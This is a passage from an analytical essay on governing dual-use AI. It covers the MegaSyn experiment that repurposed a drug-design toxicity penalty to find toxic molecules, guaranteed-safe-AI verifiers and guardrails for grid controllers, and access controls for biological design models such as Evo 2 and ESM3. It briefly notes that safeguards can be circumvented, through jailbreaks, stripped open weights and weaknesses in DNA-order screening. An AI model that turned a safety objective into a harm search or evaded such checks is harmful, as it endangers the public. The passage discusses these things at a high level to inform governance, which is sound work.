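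Once the researchers had the result, other people had to judge whether publishing it would do harm. In a later set of slides, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, Ekins says that Spiez Laboratory reviewed and approved the paper before it was submitted. The authors had already removed some details, and the journal's editor and reviewers cut more. Publication took five months, and then the journal accidentally released the paper before telling the authors. None of the parties who helped decide what was safe to print regulates drug-design software.

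According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, Urbina and Ekins were uncomfortable when they saw the scores and wondered whether they had already crossed an ethical boundary by running the program. In his slides, Ekins credits the publication with getting more people to discuss misuse, but also asks "should it have even happened?" He now recommends weighing the benefits and risks before such work begins, which in this case would have meant judging the experiment before anyone knew its results.

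In 2022 the authors proposed several remedies:

- Scientific societies should discuss misuse at their conferences.
- Drug-discovery companies should agree on a code of conduct, drawing on the Hague Ethical Guidelines for responsible chemistry.
- People should have a hotline for reporting anyone who is developing toxic molecules for non-medical purposes.
- Universities should strengthen ethics training, especially for computing students.
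- Developers should control access to their models, as the company promised to do for its own.

A later list of ten recommendations added that software in industry and academia should be regulated and that scientists should disclose the potential for misuse when they publish. Although the experiment was on the program's specification, none of the proposals would change the program's objective. The proposed safeguards apply almost entirely to the people and institutions around it.

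### Whether the result was overstated

Von Csefalvay thinks people have long been able to misuse these tools, but he doubts that it matters much. A structure that scores well may be impossible to produce at a reasonable cost, and many drug candidates that looked promising on paper have failed in trials. Weapons designers also need much more from a compound than toxicity, so most of the 40,000 molecules are very likely useless to them. He also sees no demand for new agents, given how deadly the old ones are.

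Derek Lowe, a medicinal chemist quoted in The Japan Times (2022), supports the last point. He doubts that anyone needs a new compound to cause havoc when they could make a known nerve agent. Recent history fits this view. In the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, the British government calls Russia the gravest threat to the Chemical Weapons Convention. It accuses Russia of using Novichok nerve agents against individuals and of using riot-control agents in Ukraine. Both types of weapon existed before MegaSyn. The government also describes AI as a technology that could change the threat and could help with verification.

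Von Csefalvay's main concern is regulation. He argues that the MegaSyn researchers proposed solutions to a problem they had not shown to exist, and that alarm over their result could lead to rules that hinder research without making anyone safer. He recalls an ancient comparison of laws to cobwebs, which catch the weak and let the powerful through. A state with its own laboratories wouldn't need MegaSyn. But rules that stopped only weak attackers could still be worth having if better software was creating more such attackers, as the researchers feared. They believed that machine learning greatly lowers the technical barriers, though they conceded that causing significant harm still takes some expertise in chemistry or toxicology.

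For an attacker without that expertise, the hard part is making the compound, and MegaSyn did not help with that. The sceptics therefore seem right that the experiment did not demonstrate a usable weapon and that headlines about thousands of killer compounds were misleading. The experiment also showed that a safety term in an objective can serve as a search target. Von Csefalvay calls this trivial, but it had not occurred to the people who built the program.

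### The response of chemical-weapons bodies

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, invited Ekins to a workshop on AI in chemistry in June 2022. That month he also spoke to the Australia Group, in which governments coordinate export controls on materials that could be used to make chemical weapons. In April 2024 the OPCW held a meeting with outside experts. They included people from IBM, Google DeepMind and Accenture, according to the AiXist Consortium (2025), a non-governmental group concerned with risks from AI. A conference in Morocco followed in October, with 190 participants from 46 member states. According to the OPCW (2025), participants considered the risks but also stressed that every region should have access to AI's benefits.

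Throughout 2025 a temporary working group of 15 experts studied what AI means for the treaty. The OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the group's final report, was published in March with 16 recommendations. It cites the MegaSyn experiment as an example of how such models can, in some configurations, reduce the expertise needed to explore hazardous chemicals. The group also considered how compounds might be made, a step the experiment left out. Automated laboratories can carry out experiments for remote customers, who may never handle the materials themselves. These laboratories are now mostly in advanced research settings, but the group expects them to spread. If they do, monitoring who buys chemicals and equipment may give inspectors incomplete information, and the sceptics' argument that compounds are difficult to make will weaken.

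Two of the recommendations deal directly with misuse. The OPCW's staff should keep an up-to-date list of companies that offer AI tools for planning chemical synthesis, especially those open to the public without any checks, and try to warn them of the risks. The OPCW should also draw up a list of warning signs to help national authorities recognise misuse, such as unusual patterns of queries and the acquisition of toxic chemicals "without legitimate context". Whoever applies the list must decide what counts as legitimate, because a purchase that is routine for a pesticide company may be alarming from an unknown buyer.

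These measures are modest, since the working group can only advise, and for software companies it advises persuasion. It mentions stronger safeguards that vendors could adopt, such as checking users' identities, blocking attempts to design prohibited chemicals and testing models for dangerous abilities before release. A filter against prohibited chemicals would put a judgment about harm back inside the system. That judgment would start from a treaty that governments negotiated, so it would have a better claim to represent outsiders than a penalty chosen by one company. But the filter would be incomplete, since the group estimates that thousands of chemicals related to known agents may be similarly lethal but fall outside current controls.

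To address that gap, the group recommends that the OPCW explore AI tools that map the chemicals around known warfare agents, including models that predict toxicity, so that it can find such chemicals first and prepare for threats its lists don't yet cover. This would be much the same kind of search that MegaSyn carried out for the Swiss conference, but the group considers it protective because of who would run it and how they would use the results.

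## Safety specifications negotiated for a bounded domain

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals alone chose MegaSyn's toxicity penalty. Some researchers propose instead that the people a system will affect first agree on the outcomes it must avoid, and that a computer then prove that the risk of those outcomes stays below an agreed limit. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) call these methods "guaranteed safe AI" in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They want developers of dangerous systems to meet standards as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear plants. They doubt that testing alone is enough to meet those standards, because testers may miss a serious failure. For example, ChatGPT was evaluated for months before its release, but users got round its safeguards within a day.

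Dalrymple and colleagues hope the methods will eventually cover very general AI, but they expect narrow systems to be easier because safety often has a concrete meaning within one task. For automated medical research, they suggest a limit on how harmful the identified molecules can be.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The approach adds three parts to the AI system. One is the world model, a mathematical description of the system's surroundings. Given a state of the world and an action, it returns the possible next states and their probabilities. If the designers don't know the probabilities, the model can return a set of possible distributions, and the proof must hold for all of them. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest doing this for human behaviour, because they doubt that anyone can model people both accurately and intelligibly. A model of a power grid, for instance, could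 represent human behaviour very simply, by assuming only that each household's electricity use stays between two limits.

A world model makes the designers' assumptions explicit so that other people can check them, but it guarantees nothing by itself. Even the most ambitious version, derived rigorously from the laws of physics, wouldn't show whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells that someone has to measure.

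The safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and it protects people only from the harms that somebody has written into it. Formally, it gives each combination of a policy (a rule for choosing actions) and a world model a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that nobody is injured. The scale has a maximum so that a system can satisfy the specification completely and then has no reason to optimize further. Dalrymple and colleagues say that the specification should encode "societal risk criteria", ideally ones that people have settled by collective deliberation.

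The verifier checks the policy against the specification, using the world model to work out the policy's consequences. The strongest verifiers prove that the probability of a violation is below a fixed bound. Finding such a proof may take a powerful AI, but a program of a few hundred lines can check it, so people don't have to understand or trust the AI. Weaker verifiers produce estimates that become accurate only with more computation. No verifier can check whether the world model is true or whether the specification covers the right harms.

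Dalrymple and colleagues consider openness a major benefit of the approach. Regulators and the public can read a concrete specification and challenge its assumptions. This partly answers the complaint that nobody can appeal against a threshold hidden in an objective function, provided the developer publishes the threshold and someone has the power to change it.

### How ARIA planned to get its specifications

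The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, set up a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI to test the approach. The programme's first director was David Dalrymple, a lead author of the 2024 paper. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI that would let another AI act only within agreed limits. He hoped to demonstrate it in at least one narrow domain, such as balancing an electricity grid or managing a supply chain. He also saw a substantial risk if the work succeeded, because a method for making AI obey any specification would work just as well with one that ignored some of the people the AI affected.

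ARIA therefore included work on how to choose the specifications. Its call for proposals, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), offered £3.4 million, about 6% of the programme's budget, for up to 18 months of research, with another £1 million to follow for studying the effects on society. It asked for:

- ways for representative groups to deliberate about specifications and acceptable risks
- voting or bargaining rules for differences that deliberation can't resolve
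- ways to draw up "societal risk curves", which plot how often accidents happen against how many people they kill
- rules to make the organisations that develop the technology take its risks to others seriously

Under a risk curve, an accident that kills one person might be acceptable once every hundred years, but one that kills a hundred people only once every hundred thousand years. Engineers already use such curves for nuclear energy and aviation. The curves compactly express a society's attitude to risk, but they count deaths without showing who dies, and they leave out anything less than death.

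ARIA chose six teams whose projects, according to its *Safeguarded AI*, include public deliberation on AI specifications, AI that follows the law, better formal models of society, and voting methods for combining people's safety preferences.

The rest of the programme then changed direction. In the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025), Dalrymple said ARIA had stopped a competition for machine-learning research because he now expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the necessary abilities soon without its help. His preferred demonstration was now a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

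Nora Ammann, who succeeded him as director, published a new plan, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. She moved the £18 million for machine learning to tools for modelling and verification, and judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. She put cybersecurity first, with energy, transport and medical devices to follow as the tools mature. The programme is due to end in 2027. Ammann kept the work on preferences and wants specifications to be "defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection".

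Starting with cybersecurity makes the specifications easier to agree on, because nearly everyone who depends on a firewall wants it to keep intruders out, but it also postpones the disputes the negotiations were supposed to settle. Some of the programme's other work has relied on experts. A team studying pharmaceutical supply chains, described in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, interviewed more than 80 people in the industry. They know a great deal about what can go wrong, but patients are the ones who go without a drug when it arrives late.

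### A controller for an electricity grid

The electricity grid is a better test of negotiation than a firewall, because a shortage forces someone to go without power. *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (Dalrymple, 2025) opens with the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, which caused at least eight deaths. Grid operators keep spare power plants running to prevent such failures, and balancing supply and demand costs the British grid over £3 billion a year. An AI controller might balance the grid more cheaply and respond faster. But according to the University of Oxford's *SAGEflex*, an ARIA-funded project, the lack of safety guarantees has kept the industry from adopting AI control for the many small devices at the edge of the grid.

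Dalrymple gives two examples of safety requirements, a minimum voltage and a minimum number of minutes of backup power. With invented numbers and a limit on blackouts, a specification might contain three constraints:

- The chance of a blackout in a year is at most 1 in 10,000: P(blackout within a year) ≤ 0.0001.
- The voltage at each main substation i never falls below 95% of normal: Vᵢ(t) ≥ 0.95 × Vₙ at every time t, where Vₙ is the normal voltage.
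- The grid always has 30 minutes of backup power: E(t) ≥ 0.5 × D(t), where E is stored energy in megawatt-hours and D is demand in megawatts.

The limit of 1 in 10,000 is the one Dalrymple cites for dangerous failures at nuclear plants. The word "blackout" still needs a definition. Suppose the designers define it as a city losing more than half its supply, and the city has three districts that use equal amounts of electricity. In a shortage, the controller can then disconnect one district without causing a blackout as the specification defines it.

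Suppose that twelve times a year, a shortage forces the controller to disconnect one district for an hour. In the east, 50 residents depend on electrical medical equipment at home. The north and the south have five each.

| Policy | Total hours of disconnection | Most hours in one district | Hours without power, summed over residents with medical equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share the cuts equally | 12 | 4 | 240 |
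| Always disconnect the east | 12 | 12 | 600 |
| Alternate between north and south | 12 | 6 | 60 |

If the world model treats the city as a single customer, it includes only the first column of numbers. The three policies then have the same consequences in the model, and the verifier certifies all of them. The controller will use the cheapest. If the east is the cheapest district to disconnect, it will lose power every time, even though the policy has a valid proof of safety.

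The model must include districts before anyone can limit each district's outage hours. A limit of six hours would then rule out always disconnecting the east, but it would allow both of the other policies. To distinguish between them, the model would also have to record who relies on medical equipment. The choice of variables therefore determines which complaints can become constraints, and someone may make that choice before any of the affected people have met.

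Other effects are just as easy to omit. A gas plant that stays on as backup pollutes the air around it, and a controller that delays electric heating leaves some homes cold.

Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover all future effects "relevant to the safety specification", so an effect that nobody has named in the specification can be left out. They also say that the model needs enough detail to express the specifications people care about. The parties should therefore list their concerns before the modellers choose variables to fit them. Working in this order helps with concerns that somebody raises in time. Dalrymple acknowledged in his original plan for ARIA that a model's structure, as well as its numbers, can contain bias that is hard to notice.

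*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) treats the boundary of a system as something for the people it affects to decide. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) want the public to have a say earlier, on whether to use AI for the task at all. They note that developers often dismiss harm to third parties as an "outside" issue.

Replacing such a list with a broader constraint would still leave the modellers to define harm in terms of the model's variables. Dalrymple's original plan, for example, included a limit on the probability that the controller injures someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing, and the modellers would have to define "injured". Doing nothing is also a poor baseline here, as for the self-driving car, because a grid may fail without its controller.

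### The threshold in Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, who also worked on *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, and others proposed a related safeguard in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their Scientist AI, which estimates what the evidence supports, would act as a guardrail for another AI by judging its proposed actions. For an action a, it raises a warning if

P(harm | a) > C

where C is a threshold. It also raises one if the action would plausibly cause harm under any reasonable interpretation of the safety goals. Operators can use the warnings to block actions. A guardrail like this can judge each action as it comes up, so nobody has to prove in advance that the other AI is safe in every situation.

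Whoever deploys the guardrail has to choose the threshold C, unless a regulator has already set it, and the people who write the safety goals define harm. The rule about reasonable interpretations limits their freedom a little, because an operator can't escape a vague goal by choosing the most convenient reading. But to judge which interpretations are reasonable, the Scientist AI needs a model of what people mean. Designers who kept human models out of a narrow system would therefore bring one back by adding this guardrail.

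*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) uses simulations to show how much the threshold, C, matters. It compares several guardrails at different values of C, over 10,000 episodes in which a bad action could kill the agent. One guardrail was given the true probability of harm, which a real guardrail would not have. It prevented nearly all deaths when C was small enough, but even with this information, the probability of death was high at the more lenient threshold of C = 0.1.

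Because small risks add up, the parties have to agree on whether a threshold applies to an action, a day or a year, as well as on the number. If the grid controller acts every five minutes, it takes about 105,000 actions a year. With a limit of 1 in 100,000 on the chance that an action causes a blackout, the chance of at least one blackout in a year would be about 65% if every action reached the limit. To keep the yearly chance below 1 in 10,000, the limit for each action would have to be about one in a billion.

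### Objections and replies

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that many harms are hard to state formally. They call "harm" a vague term, note that people sometimes dispute whether anyone was harmed at all, and warn that measurable proxies for harm may fail under strong optimisation. But they argue that most approaches to AI safety need some kind of formal target, so the problem isn't unique to theirs. They add that developers can start with simple properties, such as a computer that nobody can log into without the right credentials, and that future AI could help by finding cases where two draft specifications disagree. For harm in general, they offer a version of Beckers, Chockler and Halpern's default-based definition, but concede that applying it in a complex world model is, "to put it mildly, a challenge".

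These replies work well for logins and voltages but less well for a fair distribution of power cuts. A limit on each district's hours without power is easy to write down, but people first have to decide that fairness means equal hours rather than protecting the sick.

People may never agree on which effects count as harms. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), an earlier edition of the agenda by Bengio, Kankanhalli and others, calls disagreement about how AI should behave "a fundamentally unsolvable problem", but adds that institutions such as voting can manage it acceptably. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) points out that there is no general way to combine individual preferences into consistent preferences for a whole society.

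A majority vote may not settle which district to disconnect first. Suppose three districts have equal numbers of voters, and each ranks its own disconnection last. The north would rather disconnect the east than the south, the east would rather disconnect the south than the north, and the south would rather disconnect the north than the east. A majority then prefers disconnecting the east to the south, the south to the north, and the north to the east, so every option loses to another.

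*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) replies that social choice theory, the study of voting and other collective decisions, exists to find rules that avoid such inconsistencies. Markus Brill, who leads ARIA's project on voting methods, is among the researchers seeking such rules for safety limits. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026), Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues ask which options should receive a society's consent, for example, which actions a grid system may take without human approval. Their method can approve several options or none.

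A simple rule would approve any option that half the voters find acceptable. If 40% of the city's voters live in the east, the other 60% could approve a policy of always disconnecting the east. Dong and colleagues therefore also study a veto rule. A group of s voters out of n can block an option if all of them find it unacceptable and the options they all prefer to it make up more than 1 − s/n of the list. The eastern voters can block the policy because they prefer two of the three options to it, or 67%, and they need more than 60%. If they were only 30% of the voters, they would need more than 70% and could not block it.

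The rule protects a large minority. With three options, a group needs more than a third of all voters to block anything, so the 60 residents with medical equipment are too few to do it alone. They would have to persuade others or rely on a right that doesn't depend on votes. *Aligned with Whom?* takes the more modest position that AI should follow the preferences a society clearly shares. Nearly everyone in the city wants to avoid a general blackout, so that limit could go into the specification. Where people disagree, as they may about who loses power first, there is no shared preference to follow, and whoever runs the controller will probably decide.

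Finally, the world model may be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that designers can include their uncertainty in the model. They calculate that if the model has at most an ε chance of being wrong at each step, a guarantee over n steps holds with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For the grid, even an ε of 1 in 10 million could mean a chance of about 1% that the model fails at some point in a year, which is a hundred times the limit on blackouts.

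They also argue that if an AI could reliably carry out dangerous plans, good enough world models must be possible. That may be true of a very capable AI, but a grid controller can do serious damage with a poor model because it controls the switches. Their better argument is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

They also recommend monitoring the system in use, with a simpler backup controller that takes over if events depart from the model. This should catch many errors in the variables the model contains. It won't catch the harm to the east, because the city's total supply and demand can match the model exactly while the same district loses power every time.

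## Biological design tools: filtered data, managed access and vetted users

Developers of biological design tools have tried both answers, sometimes on the same model. These tools are AI models that learn from large collections of proteins or DNA. A protein is a chain of chemical units whose order largely determines the chain's shape and what it does in a cell. A protein model can predict the shape from the order, or propose an order that should give a desired shape. A genome model learns to predict the next letter in a stretch of DNA. It can then estimate whether a mutation will do damage, or write new DNA. According to the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), such tools will probably continue to rely on patterns learned from large datasets.

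As with designed molecules, whether an output does harm depends largely on who uses it. A vaccine developer may want to know how readily a new virus spreads, and so may someone who hopes to make it spread faster. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that these models have no notion of intent and can't refuse a request, so safety depends mostly on controls outside them. Unlike MegaSyn's objective, which contained a toxicity penalty, the objective of a model that predicts the next letter of DNA has no term for harm. The model's developers can still build in a judgment about harm by choosing its training data.

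### Leaving viruses out of the training data

Evo 2 is a genome model from the Arc Institute, a Californian research organisation, and several partners. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues describe training the larger of its two versions on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA from organisms including bacteria, plants and people. They published the weights, code and training data, so they couldn't supervise anyone who used the model. They therefore left out the genomes of all viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals, plants and fungi) but kept those of viruses that infect bacteria. They wanted to avoid spreading an ability to design or alter viruses that cause disease in people.

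After the release of the first Evo model, experts warned about accidents and misuse. Brixi and colleagues worked with them on the data exclusion and safety tests for Evo 2. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* credits Tina Hernandez-Boussard and her Stanford laboratory with helping on responsible development and release. Critics of the first release therefore had some say in what Evo 2 was not trained on, though the developers decided whom to ask.

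The developers then measured what the model had lost, in three ways:

- They checked how well it predicted the DNA of the excluded viruses. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, was high.
- They compared its predictions with 18 sets of laboratory measurements showing how mutations affect proteins from viruses that infect people, including influenza, HIV, Zika and SARS-CoV-2. They found no correlation. On bacterial and human proteins, by contrast, Evo 2 was competitive with the best protein models of its type.
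- They tried to make it produce proteins from human viruses, and the results were essentially random.

These results show that the exclusion did what its designers intended in the model they released. It made Evo 2 predict one part of biology badly without giving it a model of humans. Evo 2 doesn't represent viruses as forbidden or users as suspicious.

The company EvolutionaryScale made a similar decision about ESM3, a protein model. It offers ESM3 through an interface on its own computers and has published a smaller version for non-commercial research. According to the *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*, the developers removed data related to viruses, along with some proteins from organisms on the US Department of Agriculture's list of select agents and toxins, before training the open version on 2.78 billion natural proteins. They also filtered potentially harmful keywords from the part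 of the model that describes what a protein does. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, cite evidence that removing viral proteins noticeably lowered ESM3's scores on virus-related tests.

The two teams excluded different data. Evo 2's developers kept viruses that infect bacteria, while the ESM3 model card describes removing viral data in general. EvolutionaryScale also relied on a government list for part of its decision about what to exclude. Later work has questioned whether such exclusions remain effective once a model's weights are public, and Brixi and colleagues themselves warned that people might circumvent theirs.

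An exclusion limits honest virologists as much as attackers. Evo 2 is little help in predicting how influenza will mutate before next winter's vaccine. The excluded group also contains the viruses of plants and farm animals, so the exclusion affects much research with no direct connection to human epidemics. One of the 18 sets of measurements concerned an adeno-associated virus, a type that doctors commonly use to carry genes into patients. Gene-therapy laboratories therefore lose some of the model's help too, and they can't regain it by proving that their work is legitimate.

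Other scientists gain from the same decision. Brixi and colleagues also used Evo 2 to classify mutations in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, and report better results than earlier methods. A cancer geneticist can download the whole model without asking anyone, partly because the developers removed data that would have made such a release more dangerous. Virologists lose the most in exchange for that openness. The trade is defensible, but the developers decided for all of these scientists whose research mattered less to an open release.

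### Controlling access to the riskiest data

Filtering one model's training data doesn't stop another developer from training on the same viruses. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) therefore propose controls on the data itself, and want a public process to replace decisions that each developer makes alone. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) presented the idea in *Science*. Hernandez-Boussard co-wrote both papers, as did Jassi Pannu, another of Evo 2's authors.

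The proposal sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), according to what an AI model could learn from them.

| Level | Kind of data | Main condition for access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | The vast majority of biological data | None |
| BDL-1 | Sequences and structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with records of use |
| BDL-2 | Data on how certain animal viruses behave, such as which hosts they infect | Verified identity |
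| BDL-3 | Data on how viruses that infect people behave, such as how they spread | Approval of the intended use |
| BDL-4 | Data on variants of potential pandemic viruses that are more dangerous than the natural ones | Advance screening |

For the top two levels, researchers would work inside a trusted research environment. They would send their code to a secure computer that holds the data, and staff would check the results before releasing them. OpenSAFELY already handles health records in England this way, but it isn't used to train large AI models, which takes far more computing power.

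Evo 2's developers excluded roughly the viral data that this scheme puts at BDL-1, its lowest restricted level. That exclusion affects everyone who uses the model, whereas the scheme would let a virologist train a model on new data of the same kind after registering. This would restrict legitimate research less, but it requires an institution that can tell which applicants are legitimate.

Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues would apply the controls only to newly created data. Yassif, a biosecurity specialist writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, explains that removing information already on the internet would probably fail and could damage public health systems that depend on it. Most of the data for future models doesn't exist yet, so there is still time to decide who may have it. Yassif leaves open how broad the controls must be, including whether they can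 cover only human pathogens.

The answer depends on Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues' stated assumption that a model's abilities stay close to the information in its data, which would make measurements of how a virus behaves more dangerous than its sequence alone. But some models already predict how well viruses will fare from sequences alone. If larger models can generally do this, the levels will need revision, and more data may have to move to a higher level.

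The 2026 proposal is unusually specific about who would decide. Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board of experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics, which would write clear rules for classifying data. The scientist leading a project would classify its data before collecting any. A local or regional committee would then review that classification by a guaranteed deadline, and the scientist could appeal to an independent body. The rules would apply to private companies as well as government-funded laboratories.

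These details respond to past failures. At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), staff committees decide who may see human genetic data. Some requests have taken months, scientists have complained of arbitrary decisions, and appeals are difficult or impossible. A board with deadlines and appeals should do better, but its members would still all be experts, and the people a released virus would infect have no obvious place in the process.

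Epidemics are the hardest case for data controls. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), by an academic at the University of Virginia, considers a scenario in which the levels were in force during the first weeks of that pandemic. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues would lift the restrictions on data about any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. But someone must first decide that the outbreak is significant, which is least clear in the early days, when fast sharing helps most. Scientists facing a new virus also rely on what they know about its relatives, which an exemption for the outbreak virus alone might not cover.

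Secrecy also makes models harder to check. *The time window before biological AI spreads* notes that outsiders without access to a model's data can't easily evaluate what the model might be able to do. A trusted research environment could admit independent testers as well as developers, but its rules would have to allow it.

### NTI's four risk levels

Managed access limits who can use a tool without reducing what the tool can do. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, January 2026) sets out NTI's plan for it, which drew on more than 30 experts. The plan sorts tools into four levels by how much each could help someone do harm. A tool's level can rise if it is built on new experimental data, can produce working designs unlike anything in nature, or can handle many kinds of organism.

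| Risk level and example | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through an interface |
|---|---|---|
| 1, very low: predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Everyone | Everyone |
| 2, low: a general protein or genome model that nobody has tested in the laboratory | Identifiable, legitimate users | Everyone |
| 3, medium: designs gene-therapy viruses that existing immunity won't stop | Legitimate users with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
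| 4, high: trained on dangerous pathogens, with new laboratory data on how variants behave | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs the tool | Legitimate users with a reason to use the tool |

The full model means the code, data and weights. Anyone who has them can remove safeguards and pass the model on, and the developer cannot take it back, so Carter and Butchello would allow full open release only at Level 1. An interface keeps the model on the developer's computers, where the developer can watch for odd patterns, refuse some requests and close accounts. Because of this oversight, a tool at Levels 2 to 4 offered through an interface needs only the user checks that apply one level lower.

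Suppose a graduate student at a small university wants the gene-therapy tool at Level 3. To use it through the interface, she needs a working email address or phone number and some link to a relevant institution or group. To download it, she must also confirm her identity, perhaps with a passport or a video call. She must show that she belongs to the scientific community, for instance through publications or conferences, and complete any available safety training. At Level 4, the developer would also check her project documents and might call a colleague who knows her plans.

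Carter and Butchello add that the interface may help her more than the download would. Running a large model takes expensive computers and some technical skill, so most people can still be unable to use a model that anyone may download. This is a good argument for offering an interface but a weaker one for withholding the weights, since a developer could provide both.

The framework moves the judgment about harm out of the model but leaves it mostly with developers, who assign the risk level to their own tools. Assessing that risk properly requires knowing how weapons programmes work and where they get stuck, and Carter and Butchello acknowledge that many developers lack this knowledge. They offer lists of misuse scenarios as a substitute, and say that decisions about users will also ultimately rest on good-faith judgments.

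### What existing restrictions show

Google DeepMind already uses a form of managed access for AlphaFold 3, its protein structure prediction model. Carter and Butchello report that anyone can use a version through a web server, while people with an academic or other non-commercial affiliation can download the weights. *Protein Set Transformer*, a paper about a different model, reports that the server also rejects certain viral proteins.

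These restrictions seem to reflect more than a judgment about harm. A university can have the weights and a pharmaceutical company can't, though the company is no more likely to build a weapon. Carter and Butchello say that companies weigh both security and commercial interests in such decisions.

Actual releases also don't follow the order of NTI's levels. A structure predictor like AlphaFold 3 looks close to the Level 1 example, which anyone could download in full, but DeepMind restricts access to it. Evo 2 fits the description of a general genome model at Level 2, but its developers released it in full to everyone. Leaving viruses out of the training data may justify a lower level for Evo 2. But a developer's business and attitude to openness seem to influence a release at least as much as its estimate of the danger.

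Developers sometimes have to restrict research data as well as models. A study published in Science examined weaknesses in the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders, and the study team concluded that some of its data and software could help people get past those checks. Microsoft and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) therefore announced tiered access to the material in October 2025. Tiered access can give other scientists the details they need to verify the study and repair the checks without making those details public.

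Carter and Butchello also interviewed people behind six restricted or partly restricted resources, without naming them. Most had judged the risks case by case with little guidance. One small organisation planned to check each user's identity, affiliation and reasons. It expected to spend staff time on every applicant and to pay lawyers. A foundation that shares datasets used passwords mainly to protect its contributors' right to publish first.

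Two American national laboratories had the staff and computers to manage access without difficulty. One of them had built a detailed model of how epidemics would spread in the United States. The government sponsor told the scientists to restrict the model, and they believed that deciding this alone would have been much harder. Federal agencies now send questions to the laboratory, which runs the model and explains the results in briefings. Few journals are willing to publish the scientists' work, because most require open access to the model.

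The burden on researchers may matter more than the technical obstacles. In *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), the University of Virginia academic describes serving on promotion committees. It took years to persuade such committees to value open-source software, and most still wouldn't count a managed release as a comparable achievement. Hosting a tool also costs money for as long as people use it. A young researcher who follows NTI's advice may therefore spend more and receive less credit than one who just uploads the weights. Carter and Butchello want funders to pay for computing and shared platforms, which would help with the expense but not the lack of credit.

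### Institutions that vouch for scientists

Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, focus on the user. Their three-part scheme draws on the rules against money laundering, under which banks verify their customers' identities and then watch their transactions for suspicious patterns.

First, a researcher applies through an institution, such as a university, hospital or company laboratory. The institution confirms who the researcher is, reviews the proposed use and vouches for both. The organisation that hosts the tool decides which institutions it trusts, and can set stricter requirements for more dangerous models. It also rejects anyone on government sanctions lists or convicted under biological weapons laws.

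Second, software compares each output with known pathogens and hazardous functions. If it finds a match, the host may hold the output back while a person reviews it against the researcher's declared purpose, but the user isn't automatically blocked.

Third, the host looks for patterns over months, such as repeated warnings or work that drifts from the declared purpose. Only a person can suspend an account. To detect drift, the monitoring software must represent what researchers normally do, so the system around the tool can contain a model of human behavior even when the tool itself has none.

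Feldman and colleagues illustrate the review with two researchers whose outputs both resemble viral proteins. One has declared that she is developing an influenza vaccine. The software flags her sequences, a reviewer sees that they fit her project, and she continues her work. The other has said that he studies the genomes of mitochondria, the parts of cells that supply energy. Nothing in his stated project explains why his sequences resemble viral proteins, so the host investigates further.

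The declared purpose lets the host distinguish the two researchers, whereas a filter that rejected viral sequences would stop both and an open model would stop neither. Narayanan and Kapoor had this kind of context in mind when they argued that safety isn't a property of a model. The mismatch between the second researcher's request and his declared purpose gives someone a reason to ask, but it doesn't prove that he is dangerous, since he may have changed projects or made a mistake.

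### How much an output can reveal

The case for vetting users rests on the claim that nobody can reliably tell from an output whether it is dangerous, so hosts should ask whether they trust the person who produced it. Feldman and colleagues point out that comparison with known pathogens inherently misses new designs, and that scientists can't yet reliably predict from a sequence whether it will cause disease. *From prompts to genomes* supports the first point, noting that genome models have already produced working viruses that infect bacteria and differ substantially from natural ones. As designs become more novel, comparing them with known sequences becomes less informative.

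The claim is convincing for novel designs but too strong for familiar ones. In the example of the two researchers, the review could begin only because the software correctly recognised both outputs as similar to viral proteins. A truly new design might trigger no warning, and then no one would consider the declared purpose. Much of the monitoring over time also relies on accumulated warnings. For the outputs that are hardest to judge, the scheme would therefore depend mainly on the institution's original decision to vouch.

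To illustrate what a declared purpose contributes, suppose that in one year the software flags 201 users of a tool, 200 of them honest and one intending to cause harm. If 190 of the honest users had declared work on viruses, reviewers can clear them quickly and concentrate on the rest, which removes most of the burden on legitimate research. But reviewers will find the dangerous user only if that person's declared purpose doesn't fit the output. If it does fit, the outcome depends on how carefully the institution checked the purpose beforehand.

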